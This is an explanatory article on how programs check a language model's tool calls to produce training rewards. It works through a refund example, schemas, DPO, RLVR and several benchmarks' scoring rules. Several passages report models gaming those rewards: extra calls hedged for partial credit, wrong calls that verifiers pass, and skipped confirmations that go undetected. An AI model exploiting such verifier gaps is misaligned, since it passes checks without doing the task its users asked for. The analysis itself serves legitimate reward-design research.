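# Automatically verifiable preference signals for tool use

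## What is a tool call, and which parts of it can a program check?

An automatically verifiable preference signal for tool use is a label that a program assigns to a language model's attempt to use software. If one attempt passes a test and another fails, training steers the model towards attempts like the first. Developers train models to search the web, query databases, run code and move money, and they want such labels because people can't grade every attempt.

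A language model by itself can only produce text. Nathan Lambert's lecture *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents* gives two examples of requests that call for tools. Asked who is president today, a model may have only its training data to go on, which could be out of date. Asked to rename the papers in a downloads folder, it can describe the action but can't carry it out. With tools, the model writes a structured request, a surrounding program executes it and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model continues writing. Lambert reserves the term "function calling" for cases where the request must conform to a declared schema, a machine-readable description of the tool. Most of what follows depends on this requirement, because it lets a program check the request against the schema.

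### One call from start to finish

Suppose an online shop lets a model answer its customers, and a customer writes "Refund order 118 to the card I paid with". The shop offers the model two tools: `get_order(order_id)`, which looks up an order, and `refund_order(order_id, method)`, which pays the money back. The model never sees the code behind them. It sees their schemas, and the one for the refund tool might look like this:

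```json
{
  "name": "refund_order",
  "description": "Refund an order in full.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "integer"},
      "method": {"type": "string",
                 "enum": ["original_card", "gift_card"]}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "method"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The layout follows OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*. The `properties` entry names the arguments and their types, `enum` lists the only values that `method` may take, `required` names the arguments that a call must include, and the last line forbids arguments not listed in `properties`. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets software makers offer tools to any model, uses a very similar format.

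A careful model looks before it pays. It calls `get_order` with the number 118, and the shop's software answers that the order cost 40 dollars and that the customer paid by card. The model then writes the call that matters:

```json
{"name": "refund_order",
 "arguments": {"order_id": 118, "method": "original_card"}}
```

The shop's software parses this text, runs the function and returns a response, such as `{"status": "refunded", "amount": 40}`. With that response in its context, the model writes its final answer, telling the customer that $40 is being refunded to their card.

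The whole sequence of messages, calls and responses is a trajectory. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *VERLTOOL*, a software framework for training models with tools, write it as

$$\tau = \{a_0, o_0, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{n-1}, o_{n-1}, a_n\}$$

where each $a_i$ is text that the model wrote and each $o_i$ is what a tool sent back. Here $a_0$ is the lookup, $a_1$ the refund and $a_2$ the message to the customer. Training code has to keep the two kinds of text apart. It usually masks the $o_i$ when it updates the model, since the aim is to improve the model's calls and there is no use in teaching it to predict the shop's database.

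### Five attempts and five checks

Models do not always get this right. The table shows five attempts at the refund call, four of them wrong.

| Attempt | Arguments written for `refund_order` | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Broken JSON | `{"order_id": 118, "method": "original_card"` | The closing brace is missing |
| Missing argument | `{"order_id": 118}` | No method |
| Wrong order | `{"order_id": 181, "method": "original_card"}` | Two digits have changed places; the tool reports a success |
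| Gift card | `{"order_id": 118, "method": "gift_card"}` | The money goes to the wrong place; the tool reports a success |
| Right refund | `{"order_id": 118, "method": "original_card"}` | None |

A verifier is a program that takes a call or a trajectory and returns a pass, a fail or a score. Five kinds are in common use, and they run roughly from weak to strong:

1. The call parses. This takes a JSON parser and nothing else. It catches the broken JSON and lets the other three wrong attempts through.
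2. The call fits the schema. The schema must exist, as it does wherever a model calls functions in Lambert's sense. This check also catches the missing argument, and it would catch a refund by "cheque".
3. The call ran without error. Now there must be a live tool, or a working copy of one. In this example the check catches nothing new, because the refund of order 181 and the refund to a gift card both go through.
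4. The call matches a reference call. Somebody must first have stored a call taken as correct, here a refund of order 118 to the original card. The comparison catches the wrong order and the gift card.
5. The end state is right. This requires an environment, such as a copy of the shop's database, that a program can reset before every attempt, together with a record of what the database should contain afterwards. The check catches the same four wrong attempts, and it also catches damage elsewhere in the trajectory: a model that refunds order 118 correctly and then refunds order 120 as well has made one perfect call and still left the wrong result behind.

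The checks are ordered by how much a pass tells you about the task, but passing a more informative check doesn't always mean a call would pass the less informative ones. For example, comparing a call with a reference doesn't require a live tool, so the call can match even when the payment service is down.

Execution success is easy to collect, but a call can run without being right. The Model Context Protocol separates protocol errors, where the request is malformed, from tool execution errors, which cover failures of the underlying service, invalid input and breaches of business rules. A tool marks an execution error with the flag `isError: true`, which a verifier can read. An accepted proposal to the standard, *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, put bad arguments in the second group so that the model would see the message and could correct itself. But the flag covers only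 mistakes that the tool's programmer thought to test for. The tools in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with simulated customers of a shop and an airline, check for some mistakes and not others. A payment method that is absent from the customer's profile produces the message "Error: payment not found". The tools don't check the number of bags to charge for, which depends on the passenger's membership and cabin class, so the model has to work it out from the written policy. The refund of order 181 passes the third check with the shop's `refund_order` as written, but it might well fail if the tool rejected orders belonging to other people.

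The first two checks can become useless. OpenAI's guide describes a strict mode that makes calls reliably follow the schema, and Lambert notes that production systems get valid JSON by constraining which tokens (the fragments of text a model writes one at a time) the model may produce. Every call then parses and fits the schema, so neither check can help separate good calls from bad ones. Tool design can prevent other mistakes too. The guide advises developers not to ask the model for values they already have. If the customer has picked an order from a menu, the tool can be `submit_refund()` with no order number, and ordinary code supplies 118, so the model can't swap two digits in the order number.

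At the strong end, τ-bench includes a retail task similar to the running example. A customer wants to return a water bottle, and the correct write to the database is a single call that specifies the order, the item and the credit card. When the conversation ends, a program compares the final database with the annotated goal and searches the model's messages for facts the customer needed, such as the amount 54.04. The reward is the product of the two results, so failing either check makes it zero. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success. The shop's policy requires the model to get the customer's confirmation before a return, but a model that doesn't ask leaves the database in the same state.

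### From a verdict to a training signal

Preference signals usually come from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, labellers read two answers to the same prompt and say which is better, and training pushes the model towards the answers they chose. Verifiers can replace these labellers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) say the appeal is avoiding the cost of human labelling, and Yao and colleagues say the database comparison also avoids subjective and noisy judgments.

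Automatic checking still requires human work, but most of it comes before grading begins. To make the τ-bench comparison fair, its makers had to word every task so that only one final database was possible. They ran each of the 115 retail tasks more than 40 times with a model and looked for ambiguities in those where it rarely succeeded. After that, grading another attempt takes no human time, which makes it practical to grade the very large numbers of attempts used in training.

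A verdict can enter training as a preference pair: two responses to the same context $x$, of which one, $y_w$, is chosen and the other, $y_l$, is rejected. The right refund and the gift-card refund make such a pair. To learn from pairs one needs a link between preferences and scores, and the standard link is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state as

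$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

where $r_1 = r(x,y_1)$ and $r_2 = r(x,y_2)$ are numerical scores for the two responses and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. In words: the further one response's score lies above the other's, the more likely it is to be the preferred one. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. A reward model is a network trained to produce these scores, and its training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ averaged over the pairs, which pulls the chosen score above the rejected one.

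The model is a theory of human choice that allows for disagreement, but a program labels the right refund as better every time. The formula's probability approaches 1 only as the gap between the scores grows without limit, so when the labels are perfectly consistent, widening the gap always lowers the loss.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed for skipping the reward model. They began from the objective that training on human feedback already used: make the expected score high while keeping the trained model $\pi_\theta$ close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the same model as it stood before this stage. The best possible model under that objective has a known form, and solving it for the score gives

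$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises movement away from the reference model. The term $Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute, but it depends on the context alone, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same context. It therefore cancels, which leaves a loss with no separate score in it:

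$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log q(y_w) - \beta \log q(y_l)\big)\big]$$

where the ratio $q(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is how many times likelier the response is under the trained model than under the reference model.

The loss falls as the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one, with each measured against its starting probability. Before training, both ratios equal 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the right refund and halves that of the gift-card refund, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss on this pair drops to about 0.626. The update is largest for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied the method to tool use in *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models*. They built the pairs from the successful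 and failed branches of recorded searches, so they needed no new human labels.

The other route feeds the verdict to the model directly as a reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, for the following objective:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[v(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

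The objective gives the model a reward of $\alpha$ for each attempt that passes the verifier and subtracts a penalty, the KL term, for drifting from the reference model. It is the same objective used in training from human feedback, with a verification function $v$ in place of the reward model. The recipe set $\alpha$ to 10. Its roughly 30,000 training prompts covered mathematics and precisely worded instructions, with no tool use, and the gains were modest. On GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, the model with 8 billion parameters rose from 84.3 to 87.6 per cent, while the 70-billion model stayed at 93.5. When the developers added a learned reward model's scores to the verifier's reward, GSM8K results were worse than with the verifier's reward alone.

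DPO can train on a fixed set of preference pairs that someone collected and had time to inspect beforehand. In RLVR, the verifier must grade new attempts throughout training, including kinds its programmer never saw. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm now most closely associated with RLVR, scores each attempt relative to the model's other attempts at the same prompt.

### Wrong verdicts

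A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier passes, and a false negative is a right response that it fails. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, write $r^*$ for the reward the designer intends and $\tilde r$ for the reward the verifier gives, and define the two rates as

$$\rho^+ = P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r^* = 0), \qquad \rho^- = P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r^* = 1)$$

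On the five refund attempts, a verifier that only parses the call has a false-positive rate of three in four. Checking the schema lowers the rate to two in four, and running the tool does not lower it further. The reference comparison and the end-state check both have a rate of zero, but five attempts are very weak evidence. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a study that searches verifiers for such errors, similarly cautions that its own zeros apply only to the cases it generated.

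False negatives tend to come from checks that are too literal. If the stored reference for the customer's message is the refund call, a model that sensibly begins with `get_order` fails the comparison on its first call. Gupta and Joshi give a mathematical example, where a checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2".

A false-positive rate is the share of wrong calls that pass, which is easy to confuse with the share of passing calls that are wrong. The second share also depends on how often the model is right. For example, say a verifier passes every right call and half of the wrong ones. If a model gets 90 of 100 calls right, 5 of the 95 passing calls are wrong, or about one in twenty. If a weaker model gets only 10 right, 45 of the 55 passing calls are wrong, so most of the examples the verifier accepts as good are bad.

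*Before the Model Learns the Bug* treats false positives as the more dangerous error because they give full reward to responses that don't solve the task. The model can find such responses without seeing the verifier's code. Some of its attempts happen to pass, and training makes those more frequent. If the shop rewarded every refund that ran without error, a gift-card refund would earn the same reward as the refund the customer asked for.

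## How can a single call be checked?

A model's output may mix a call with reasoning, markers and remarks to the user, so a verifier must extract and parse the call before judging it. Developers disagree about how strict this step should be. The benchmark *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) uses a further prompt to repair broken JSON before it compares the call with the right answer. When Paprunia, Kharidia and Doshi (2025) trained small models in *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning*, they gave zero reward to any output with text before or after the JSON, even if the call was right. They had first tried a milder penalty, but the models kept wrapping correct calls in explanations.

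The better policy depends on the software that will run the call. If the software tolerates a stray sentence, scoring the call zero is a false negative. If it stops at the first unexpected character, repairing the JSON hides a real failure.

Valid JSON is weak evidence of a good call. Before training, one model that Paprunia and colleagues tested, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, wrote valid JSON for every test request but got the whole call right only 6.1 per cent of the time.

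The next check is schema validation. A program checks that the function's name matches an available tool, that the call includes every required argument and no unknown ones, and that each value has the declared type. The name needs checking because models sometimes invent tools. In an example from Paprunia and colleagues, an untrained model called `qr_code_image_generator` when the tool's name was `qr_code_image`, and it also omitted the image size. A validator always catches the invented name, but it catches the missing size only if the schema lists that argument as required. Similarly, if the online shop's schema declared `method` as a plain string instead of listing the permitted values, a refund by "cheque" would pass.

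The execution check runs the call to see whether it fails. The function may raise an exception, a web service may return an error code, or the call may time out. Timeouts are hard to interpret because a correct call can time out when the server is slow.

### APIGen's three filters

Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024) ran these checks in sequence in *APIGen*, a Salesforce pipeline that produces training data for function calling, and published how much each check rejected. A language model reads the descriptions of some tools and writes a user's request and the calls that should answer it. Three filters then remove unfit examples.

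The format filter discards output that isn't JSON with the expected fields. It also discards any call that names a function or argument that isn't in the tool descriptions, so it covers parsing and part of schema validation.

The execution filter runs the remaining calls. It runs Python functions in a separate process, and it sends real requests to web services and reads the status codes they return. When a call fails, the filter records the reason, such as a wrong argument type, a missing argument, a runtime error or a timeout.

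The semantic filter passes the request, the available functions and the results to another language model, an LLM judge, which decides whether the calls serve the request. The criteria include whether the number of calls fits what the user wanted and whether the results are relevant.

A failed run is evidence against a call only if the tool was working, so Liu and colleagues tested the tools first. They started with 16,464 web services and removed those with faulty documentation or no parameters, and those that timed out or returned errors when called with example values. That left 3,539 services, and they added 134 Python functions.

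Four models then wrote examples, with a target of 40,000 each. The last column of the table, calculated from the published counts, shows the share of examples that ran without error but failed the semantic filter.

| Model that wrote the examples | Failed format | Failed execution | Failed semantics | Kept | Ran, but failed semantics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 4,311 | 15,496 | 6,424 | 13,769 | 32% |
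| Mixtral-8x7B | 3,311 | 12,341 | 7,963 | 15,385 | 34% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 1,680 | 5,073 | 6,863 | 26,384 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat | 817 | 3,359 | 2,165 | 33,659 | 6% |

(The counts for Mixtral-8x7B add up to 39,000, although the published pass rate assumes 40,000.)

For the two weaker models, the judge rejected about a third of the examples that ran cleanly. That is a rough estimate of how often execution success is misleading, because the judge makes mistakes and some rejections reflect a senseless request, also written by the model, rather than a wrong call. For DeepSeek-V2-Chat, the strongest of the four, the judge rejected only 6 per cent, so a clean run is better evidence when it comes from a model that is usually right.

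To see whether the filtering mattered, Liu and colleagues put the examples that had failed the execution or semantic checks back into the training data. The trained models then scored lower on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of function calling, and the smaller of the two models had the larger drop. Later pipelines divide the checks in the same way. *GenesisFunc* (2026) first applies a rule checker to the tool definitions, the calls and the structure of the dialogue, then asks the language model GPT-4o to look for semantic errors and give a confidence score between 0 and 1.

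### Calls that run and are still wrong

One BFCL question concerns a loaded die. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a version of the test from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes the whole item. The user says that a six comes up 60 per cent of the time and asks for the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The tool, `calc_binomial_probability`, takes the number of trials `n`, the number of successes `k` and the probability of success `p`. The reference call is

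```python
calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)
```

and the answer is about 0.0013. Now suppose that a model overlooks the remark about the die, assumes a fair one and writes `p=0.1667`. This call parses, fits the schema and runs. It returns about 0.13, a hundred times too much, and the function has no reason to raise an error because one in six is a perfectly good probability. The BFCL item therefore requires an exact match with the correct result and doesn't settle for a clean run.

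Some tools also report failure in a form that a program can easily miss. In an example from *TOUMAII*, a large set of preference pairs for tool calls (Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues, 2026), a user needs a weather forecast for Lisbon and the temperature at a set of coordinates. The temperature tool returned `{"temperature": 27.7}`. The forecast tool, which accepts only the name "Lisboa", returned two sentences in Portuguese saying that it could not find the city "Lisbon" and that `get_locations` lists the available cities.

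The reply that Pötzsch and colleagues print contains no error code. The Model Context Protocol has a flag for failures like this, but the tool's programmer must set it. A verifier that checks only for exceptions and status codes would record a success. Searching the reply for words such as "error" or "not found" would also miss the failure, because the message is in another language. APIGen's semantic filter is more likely to catch it, because its judge reads the results and checks, among other criteria, whether they indicate a failure.

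### Comparing a call with a reference

Comparison with a reference call catches the fair-die mistake, but somebody has to decide what counts as a match.

In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) write that the field lacked a standard test partly because it is hard to decide when a call is valid. They address this by comparing syntax trees. A syntax tree is the structure that a compiler extracts from a line of code before running it, with the function's name at the top and the arguments below it. The tree omits spaces and line breaks, so two calls that differ only in layout produce the same tree. The method doesn't need a working tool, so it scales to thousands of functions.

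According to *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025), the program checks the function's name and then its parameters, with a separate rule for each data type. Lists, for instance, must have their elements in the right order. If a request needs several calls, one wrong call fails the whole answer. Names must match exactly. *UniACE* (2026), which uses a language model instead of a program to apply BFCL's rules, specifies that `Get_Weather` is wrong when the function is `get_weather`.

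Values get more latitude. According to the technical report *ChatGLM* (2024), BFCL compares a call with the function's documentation and a set of "possible answers", so an argument can have more than one right value. For the shop, such an answer key might look like this:

```json
{"refund_order": {"order_id": [118],
                  "method": ["original_card"]}}
```

Here each list has one member, but for a weather tool, the list for `city` could contain both "Paris" and "Paris, France". Whoever writes the key has to foresee every acceptable value. The scoring rules below compare each response with a single stored answer instead of using such lists.

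Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, use the strictest rule. Tool-N1 is a series of tool-using models from the chip maker NVIDIA, and its reward has two values:

$$r = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the format is correct and the call matches the reference}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The format is correct if the model has put its reasoning and its call between the prescribed markers. To compare the model's call with the stored call, the program parses both into dictionaries, sets of keys with their values, and requires the same tool name, keys and values. The order of the arguments doesn't matter. Zhang and colleagues see this as an advantage over training a model to reproduce a stored call token by token, which penalises the model for listing the arguments in a different order.

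An exact match gives no credit for a near miss. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, give partial credit by comparing three things separately. If $G$ is the list of reference calls and $P$ the list of the model's calls, the score for tool names is

$$r_{\text{name}} = \frac{|N_G \cap N_P|}{|N_G \cup N_P|}$$

where $N_G$ and $N_P$ are the sets of tool names in the two lists. This is the number of names that they share, divided by the number of different names in either. The score for argument names, or keys, applies the same fraction to each reference call and adds up the results:

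$$r_{\text{keys}} = \sum_{G_j \in G} \frac{|\text{keys}(G_j) \cap \text{keys}(P_j)|}{|\text{keys}(G_j) \cup \text{keys}(P_j)|}$$

where $P_j$ is the model's call that the program has paired with $G_j$. The score for values, $r_{\text{values}}$, is simply the number of arguments whose values equal those in the reference. When there are several calls, the program pairs them in whichever way produces the highest total. It then puts that total on a fixed scale:

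$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{r_{\text{name}} + r_{\text{keys}} + r_{\text{values}}}{S} - 3, \qquad S = 1 + |G| + \sum_{G_j \in G} |\text{keys}(G_j)|$$

$S$ is the highest possible total: one point for the names, one for the keys of each reference call and one for each value. A call with nothing right gets −3 and a perfect one gets 3. Correct format adds one point, so the maximum is 4.

For a single call with two arguments, $S$ is 4, and the name and keys account for half of it. In *ToolSample*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied training with this reward and found that a model that picks the right tool usually gets its keys right too, but that values are much harder. A call can therefore earn a good deal of credit without a single correct value. For example, if a model refunds order 999 to a gift card when both the order and the destination are wrong, its correctness score is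 still 0, halfway up the scale.

Paprunia and colleagues instead give 0.125 for valid JSON, up to 0.375 for function names and up to 0.5 for arguments. If the model makes more calls than the reference contains, they reduce the name and argument scores in proportion, so a correct refund plus two unnecessary calls to other tools scores 0.125 + 0.875/3, or about 0.42. They needed this deduction because, under a softer penalty, models hedged by making extra calls, which still earned a little credit. ToolRL's formula, as printed, uses sets of tool names, which contain each name only once, so a second call to `refund_order` is not penalized unless the implementation counts repeats. Without such a count, refunding order 118 to the card and then again as a gift card would earn full marks.

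Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, close that gap with two outright disqualifications. Their rule supplied the labels for ToolRM (Qwen), a reward model for tool use. A response scores zero if it contains a different number of calls from the reference, or if two of its calls are identical. Otherwise the program compares each reference call $c_i^*$ with the model's calls to the same tool and takes the best result:

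$$s_i = \max_{\hat c \,:\, \text{same name}} \frac{\text{number of identical key-value pairs}}{\text{number of different keys in } c_i^* \text{ and } \hat c}$$

The score of the whole response is the average of the $s_i$, and a reference call with no counterpart of the same name contributes zero. A key-value pair counts as identical if both the key and the value agree, ignoring case. If neither the reference nor the response contains a call, the score is 1. Li and colleagues discard responses that don't parse and score only the content of the rest, because different applications use different formats.

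*MATCH* (2026) contrasts Tool-N1's all-or-nothing rule with ToolRL's additive one in an overview of such rewards. It also mentions Tool-Zero, which varies how strict the partial credit is during training.

### One response under three rules

An example from TOUMAII shows how much depends on the choice of rule. A user asks for the latest price of Bitcoin, and the available tool is

```python
get_crypto_price(crypto_id: string = "bitcoin",
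                 vs_currency: string = "usd")
```

The reference call has the values "bitcoin" and "usd". A small model wrote "bitcoin" and "USD".

Under Tool-N1's rule the model's call scores 0, because one value differs. Under ToolRL's, the name earns 1 point, the keys 1 and the values 1 out of 2, which makes 3 points out of 4:

$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \tfrac{3}{4} - 3 = 1.5$$

The format adds 1, for a total of 2.5 on a scale from −3 to 4. TOUMAII rescales the total to a 0–1 range, which gives (2.5 + 3)/7 = 0.79, the figure Pötzsch and colleagues report. The ToolRM (Qwen) rule ignores capitalization, counts both pairs as identical and gives a score of 1.

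The reference scores 1 under every rule. Exact match and ToolRL therefore make the two calls a preference pair, with "usd" chosen and "USD" rejected. Under the ToolRM (Qwen) rule, the two calls tie, so they provide no preference signal.

Whether "USD" is a valid value for `vs_currency` depends on the service behind the tool. Pötzsch and colleagues point out that a case-sensitive service would reject it. But the schema declares the parameter as a string with "usd" as its default, so schema validation would pass both "USD" and "usd". Running the calls would settle the question, but TOUMAII's scores measure agreement with the reference, not successful execution. Ignoring case is sensible for currency codes but not for passwords, or for file names on a system that treats `Report.txt` and `report.txt` as different files.

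The facts are clearer in the Lisbon conversation, where the forecast tool had failed to find "Lisbon" and the user asked the model to try again, perhaps with the correct name. The reference call now requests a one-day forecast for "Lisboa", while the model again requested one for "Lisbon". Exact match gives the repeated call 0. ToolRL gives it 0.79, calculated as before, because the name, the keys and one of the two values are right. The ToolRM (Qwen) rule gives it 0.5 because one of the two pairs is identical. All three rules score the reference higher, and the tool's reply confirms that they are right.

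The table adds a third case from TOUMAII and two of the faulty refunds from the online shop. Every response is assumed to follow the required format.

| Response | Fault | Exact match (Tool-N1) | ToolRL, rescaled | ToolRM (Qwen) rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin price in "USD" | Reference has "usd" | 0 | 0.79 | 1 |
| Forecast for "Lisbon" | Reference has "Lisboa" | 0 | 0.79 | 0.5 |
| Forecast only, for the wrong number of days | Reference also asks for the temperature | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
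| Refund to a gift card | Customer wanted the original card | 0 | 0.79 | 0.5 |
| Refund with no method | Required argument is missing | 0 | 0.68 | 0.5 |

The 0.45 comes from the first turn of the Lisbon conversation, where the model made one of the two calls it needed. If each reference call has two arguments, $S$ is 7. The response earns 0.5 points for names, 1 for keys and 1 for values, for a total of 2.5 out of 7, or 0.45. The ToolRM (Qwen) rule gives it 0 because the number of calls is wrong.

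Partial credit measures how far a call is from the reference, which can be very different from how much damage the call would do. All three partly wrong calls that score 0.79 differ from their references in one value out of two, but one sends money to the wrong place and another may be fine. Under ToolRL, the refund with no method scores lower than the gift-card refund, even though it does less harm, since the shop's software would reject it and the model could try again.

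### Right calls that fail and wrong references that pass

Every argument of the Bitcoin tool has a default that matches the user's request. If the tool applies these defaults, a call with no arguments returns the same price as the reference call. Yet exact match gives it 0, and so does the ToolRM (Qwen) rule, because the two calls share no key-value pairs. ToolRL gives it the point for the name and the point for format, which comes to 0.36 after rescaling. A model that relies on the defaults therefore scores lower than one that writes "USD" and risks an error.

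The loaded die problem also has a second solution. Exactly five sixes in 20 rolls means exactly 15 non-sixes, so `n=20, k=15, p=0.4` gives the same probability as the reference call. This call would pass a comparison of results (with some tolerance for rounding) but fail a comparison of arguments, because two of its three values differ from the reference.

In the Lisbon conversation, a literal comparison can even rank the worse of two responses higher. The forecast tool's message recommended `get_locations` for finding the names of available cities. Suppose a model calls that tool before requesting the forecast again. Its call names a different tool from the reference, so it scores 0 under the ToolRM (Qwen) rule and 0.14 under ToolRL, all of it for format. The model that repeated the failed request scores 0.5 and 0.79. A preference pair labelled from these scores would favour repeating the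 failed call.

When an argument is free text, such as an email body or a search query, many wordings can work equally well, but an exact string match accepts only one. Ignoring capitalization barely helps. Pötzsch and colleagues conclude that their scores can't assess such arguments reliably and drop every candidate pair whose reference contains a text value of more than 30 words. This rule applied to about 1.65 million of their 9.65 million candidates, some of which they would have removed for other reasons anyway. Shorter texts remain in the data and pose the same problem. For example, "Refund for order 118" and "Order 118 refund" are equally good subject lines.

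The reference can also be wrong. In the first turn of the Lisbon conversation, the reference call also used "Lisbon", so that call scores 1 under all three rules even though the tool could not answer it. A model that wrote "Lisboa" instead, with everything else the same, would score 0 by exact match, 0.88 under ToolRL and 0.75 under the ToolRM (Qwen) rule, so training would teach it to prefer the name that doesn't work. TOUMAII takes its references from conversations that passed a quality filter, but a conversation can succeed because a later turn corrects an earlier mistake. Pötzsch and colleagues therefore claim that the trajectory is correct, not that each call in it is.

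Li and colleagues try to remove such references by checking the message after each call and excluding the call if that message is an unsuccessful tool response. This works only if their program detects the failure, which is hard when the response is a sentence in Portuguese.

Language models write many of the references. Tool-N1 takes 60,000 of its training examples from a dataset that APIGen produced, so if a wrong call got past APIGen's judge, the model is trained to match it exactly. Before training, Zhang and colleagues discard examples that don't parse or that call a tool missing from the list. This step kept 8,183 of 10,500 single-turn examples from another source. But a reference that wrongly refunds order 118 to a gift card would stay in the data because it parses and names a listed tool, and a model that refunded the customer's card would get a reward of zero.

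## How can the outcome be checked when several routes would do?

A stored call records one way of doing a task, so comparing calls with it can penalize a model that takes a better route, as in the Lisbon conversation. Outcome checks avoid this by testing only the result. The AI company Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent on its engineering blog. The agent may end by telling the user that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

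Checking the outcome automatically requires an environment whose contents a program can read. *AndroidWorld* (2024), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, reads the phone's files, settings and application databases. For apps that store their data in a common database format, it checks whether the expected rows were added or deleted. This is more reliable than matching what is on the screen, which can change for reasons unrelated to the task. The benchmark also checks screen elements where the underlying data is impractical to inspect.

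### A goal state for the whole database

τ-bench compares the whole final database with an annotated goal. The annotation lists only the calls that write to the database, so the model being tested can look things up in any order and any number of times. A language model plays the customer, and it can also word the request differently each time without affecting the result.

In the water bottle task, the customer wants to return the bottle and also exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions, but the shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. Either choice would be defensible, and each would leave a different database. To make only one database correct, Yao and colleagues instruct the simulated customer to prefer whichever option saves more money and to ask for both amounts. Returning the bottle saves 54.04 and the exchange saves 41.64, so the return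 is the only correct write, and the model's messages must contain both numbers.

Some tasks have too many acceptable end states to list. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extends τ-bench to technical support for mobile phones, where the customer also has tools and can, for example, switch off airplane mode. The customer may restart the phone or change a setting and change it back, and none of that matters as long as the connection works at the end. The telecom tasks therefore use assertion functions, such as `assert_service_status("connected")`, which each test only one condition.

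A program assembles these tasks from small parts. Each part has functions that create a problem (turn airplane mode on), functions that solve it (toggle airplane mode) and assertions that hold once it is solved. Parts that exclude each other or are alternatives go into the same group, and a task takes at most one part from each group. The program then creates the problem, runs the solution and confirms that every assertion holds. It also confirms that the problem persists until all the solution steps have run, which rules out tasks that a model could finish with only some of those steps.

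τ²-bench has five kinds of check in all, and each task can use some of them. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), success in the retail and airline tasks requires both the right database and the right information in the messages. Another kind, action matching, demands that every step of the stored solution appear in the trajectory, which brings the route back in.

### State and results after every turn

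BFCL's multi-turn tasks don't wait for the end of the conversation. They run in eight simulated services, including a file system, a messaging app and a trading account, and a script supplies the user's lines. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, describe the checker from its source code. It runs the model's calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on another. After each of the user's turns, it applies two tests:

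1. Both copies must have the same public attributes, meaning the ones whose names don't begin with an underscore.
2. Every result that the reference calls returned must appear among the results the model has obtained so far, in any order.

Two tests apply to each turn, and the conversation passes only if every turn passes. The first is an end-state check applied to a single turn. The second covers calls that only read data, since those don't change the state of the services. For example, if a user asks for the contents of a folder, the model must have obtained the listing.

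The second test also requires the model to follow part of the reference route. Suppose the reference for the refund is `get_order` and then `refund_order`. A model that refunds the right order to the right card without looking it up first leaves an identical database but fails, because the result of the lookup is missing. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) lists similar cases, including a model that reaches the same goal through other calls or finishes a step one turn earlier than scripted.

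Extra calls are not penalized if the final state is the same. A model can delete a file and recreate it within a turn and still pass. A wrong change of directory also passes unless a later call exposes it, because the file system stores the current directory in a private attribute, which the check ignores. But an extra call that changes the public state can make the model fail a turn it had already solved, as *Switchcraft* (2026) notes of the same scoring rule.

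### Tests that look for damage

An assertion checks only what it mentions. If the only test for the refund is whether order 118 has been refunded to the card, a model that also refunds order 120 passes. Comparing the whole database with the expected final state catches the extra refund, because any difference counts as a failure. That includes damage nobody anticipated, but also harmless differences.

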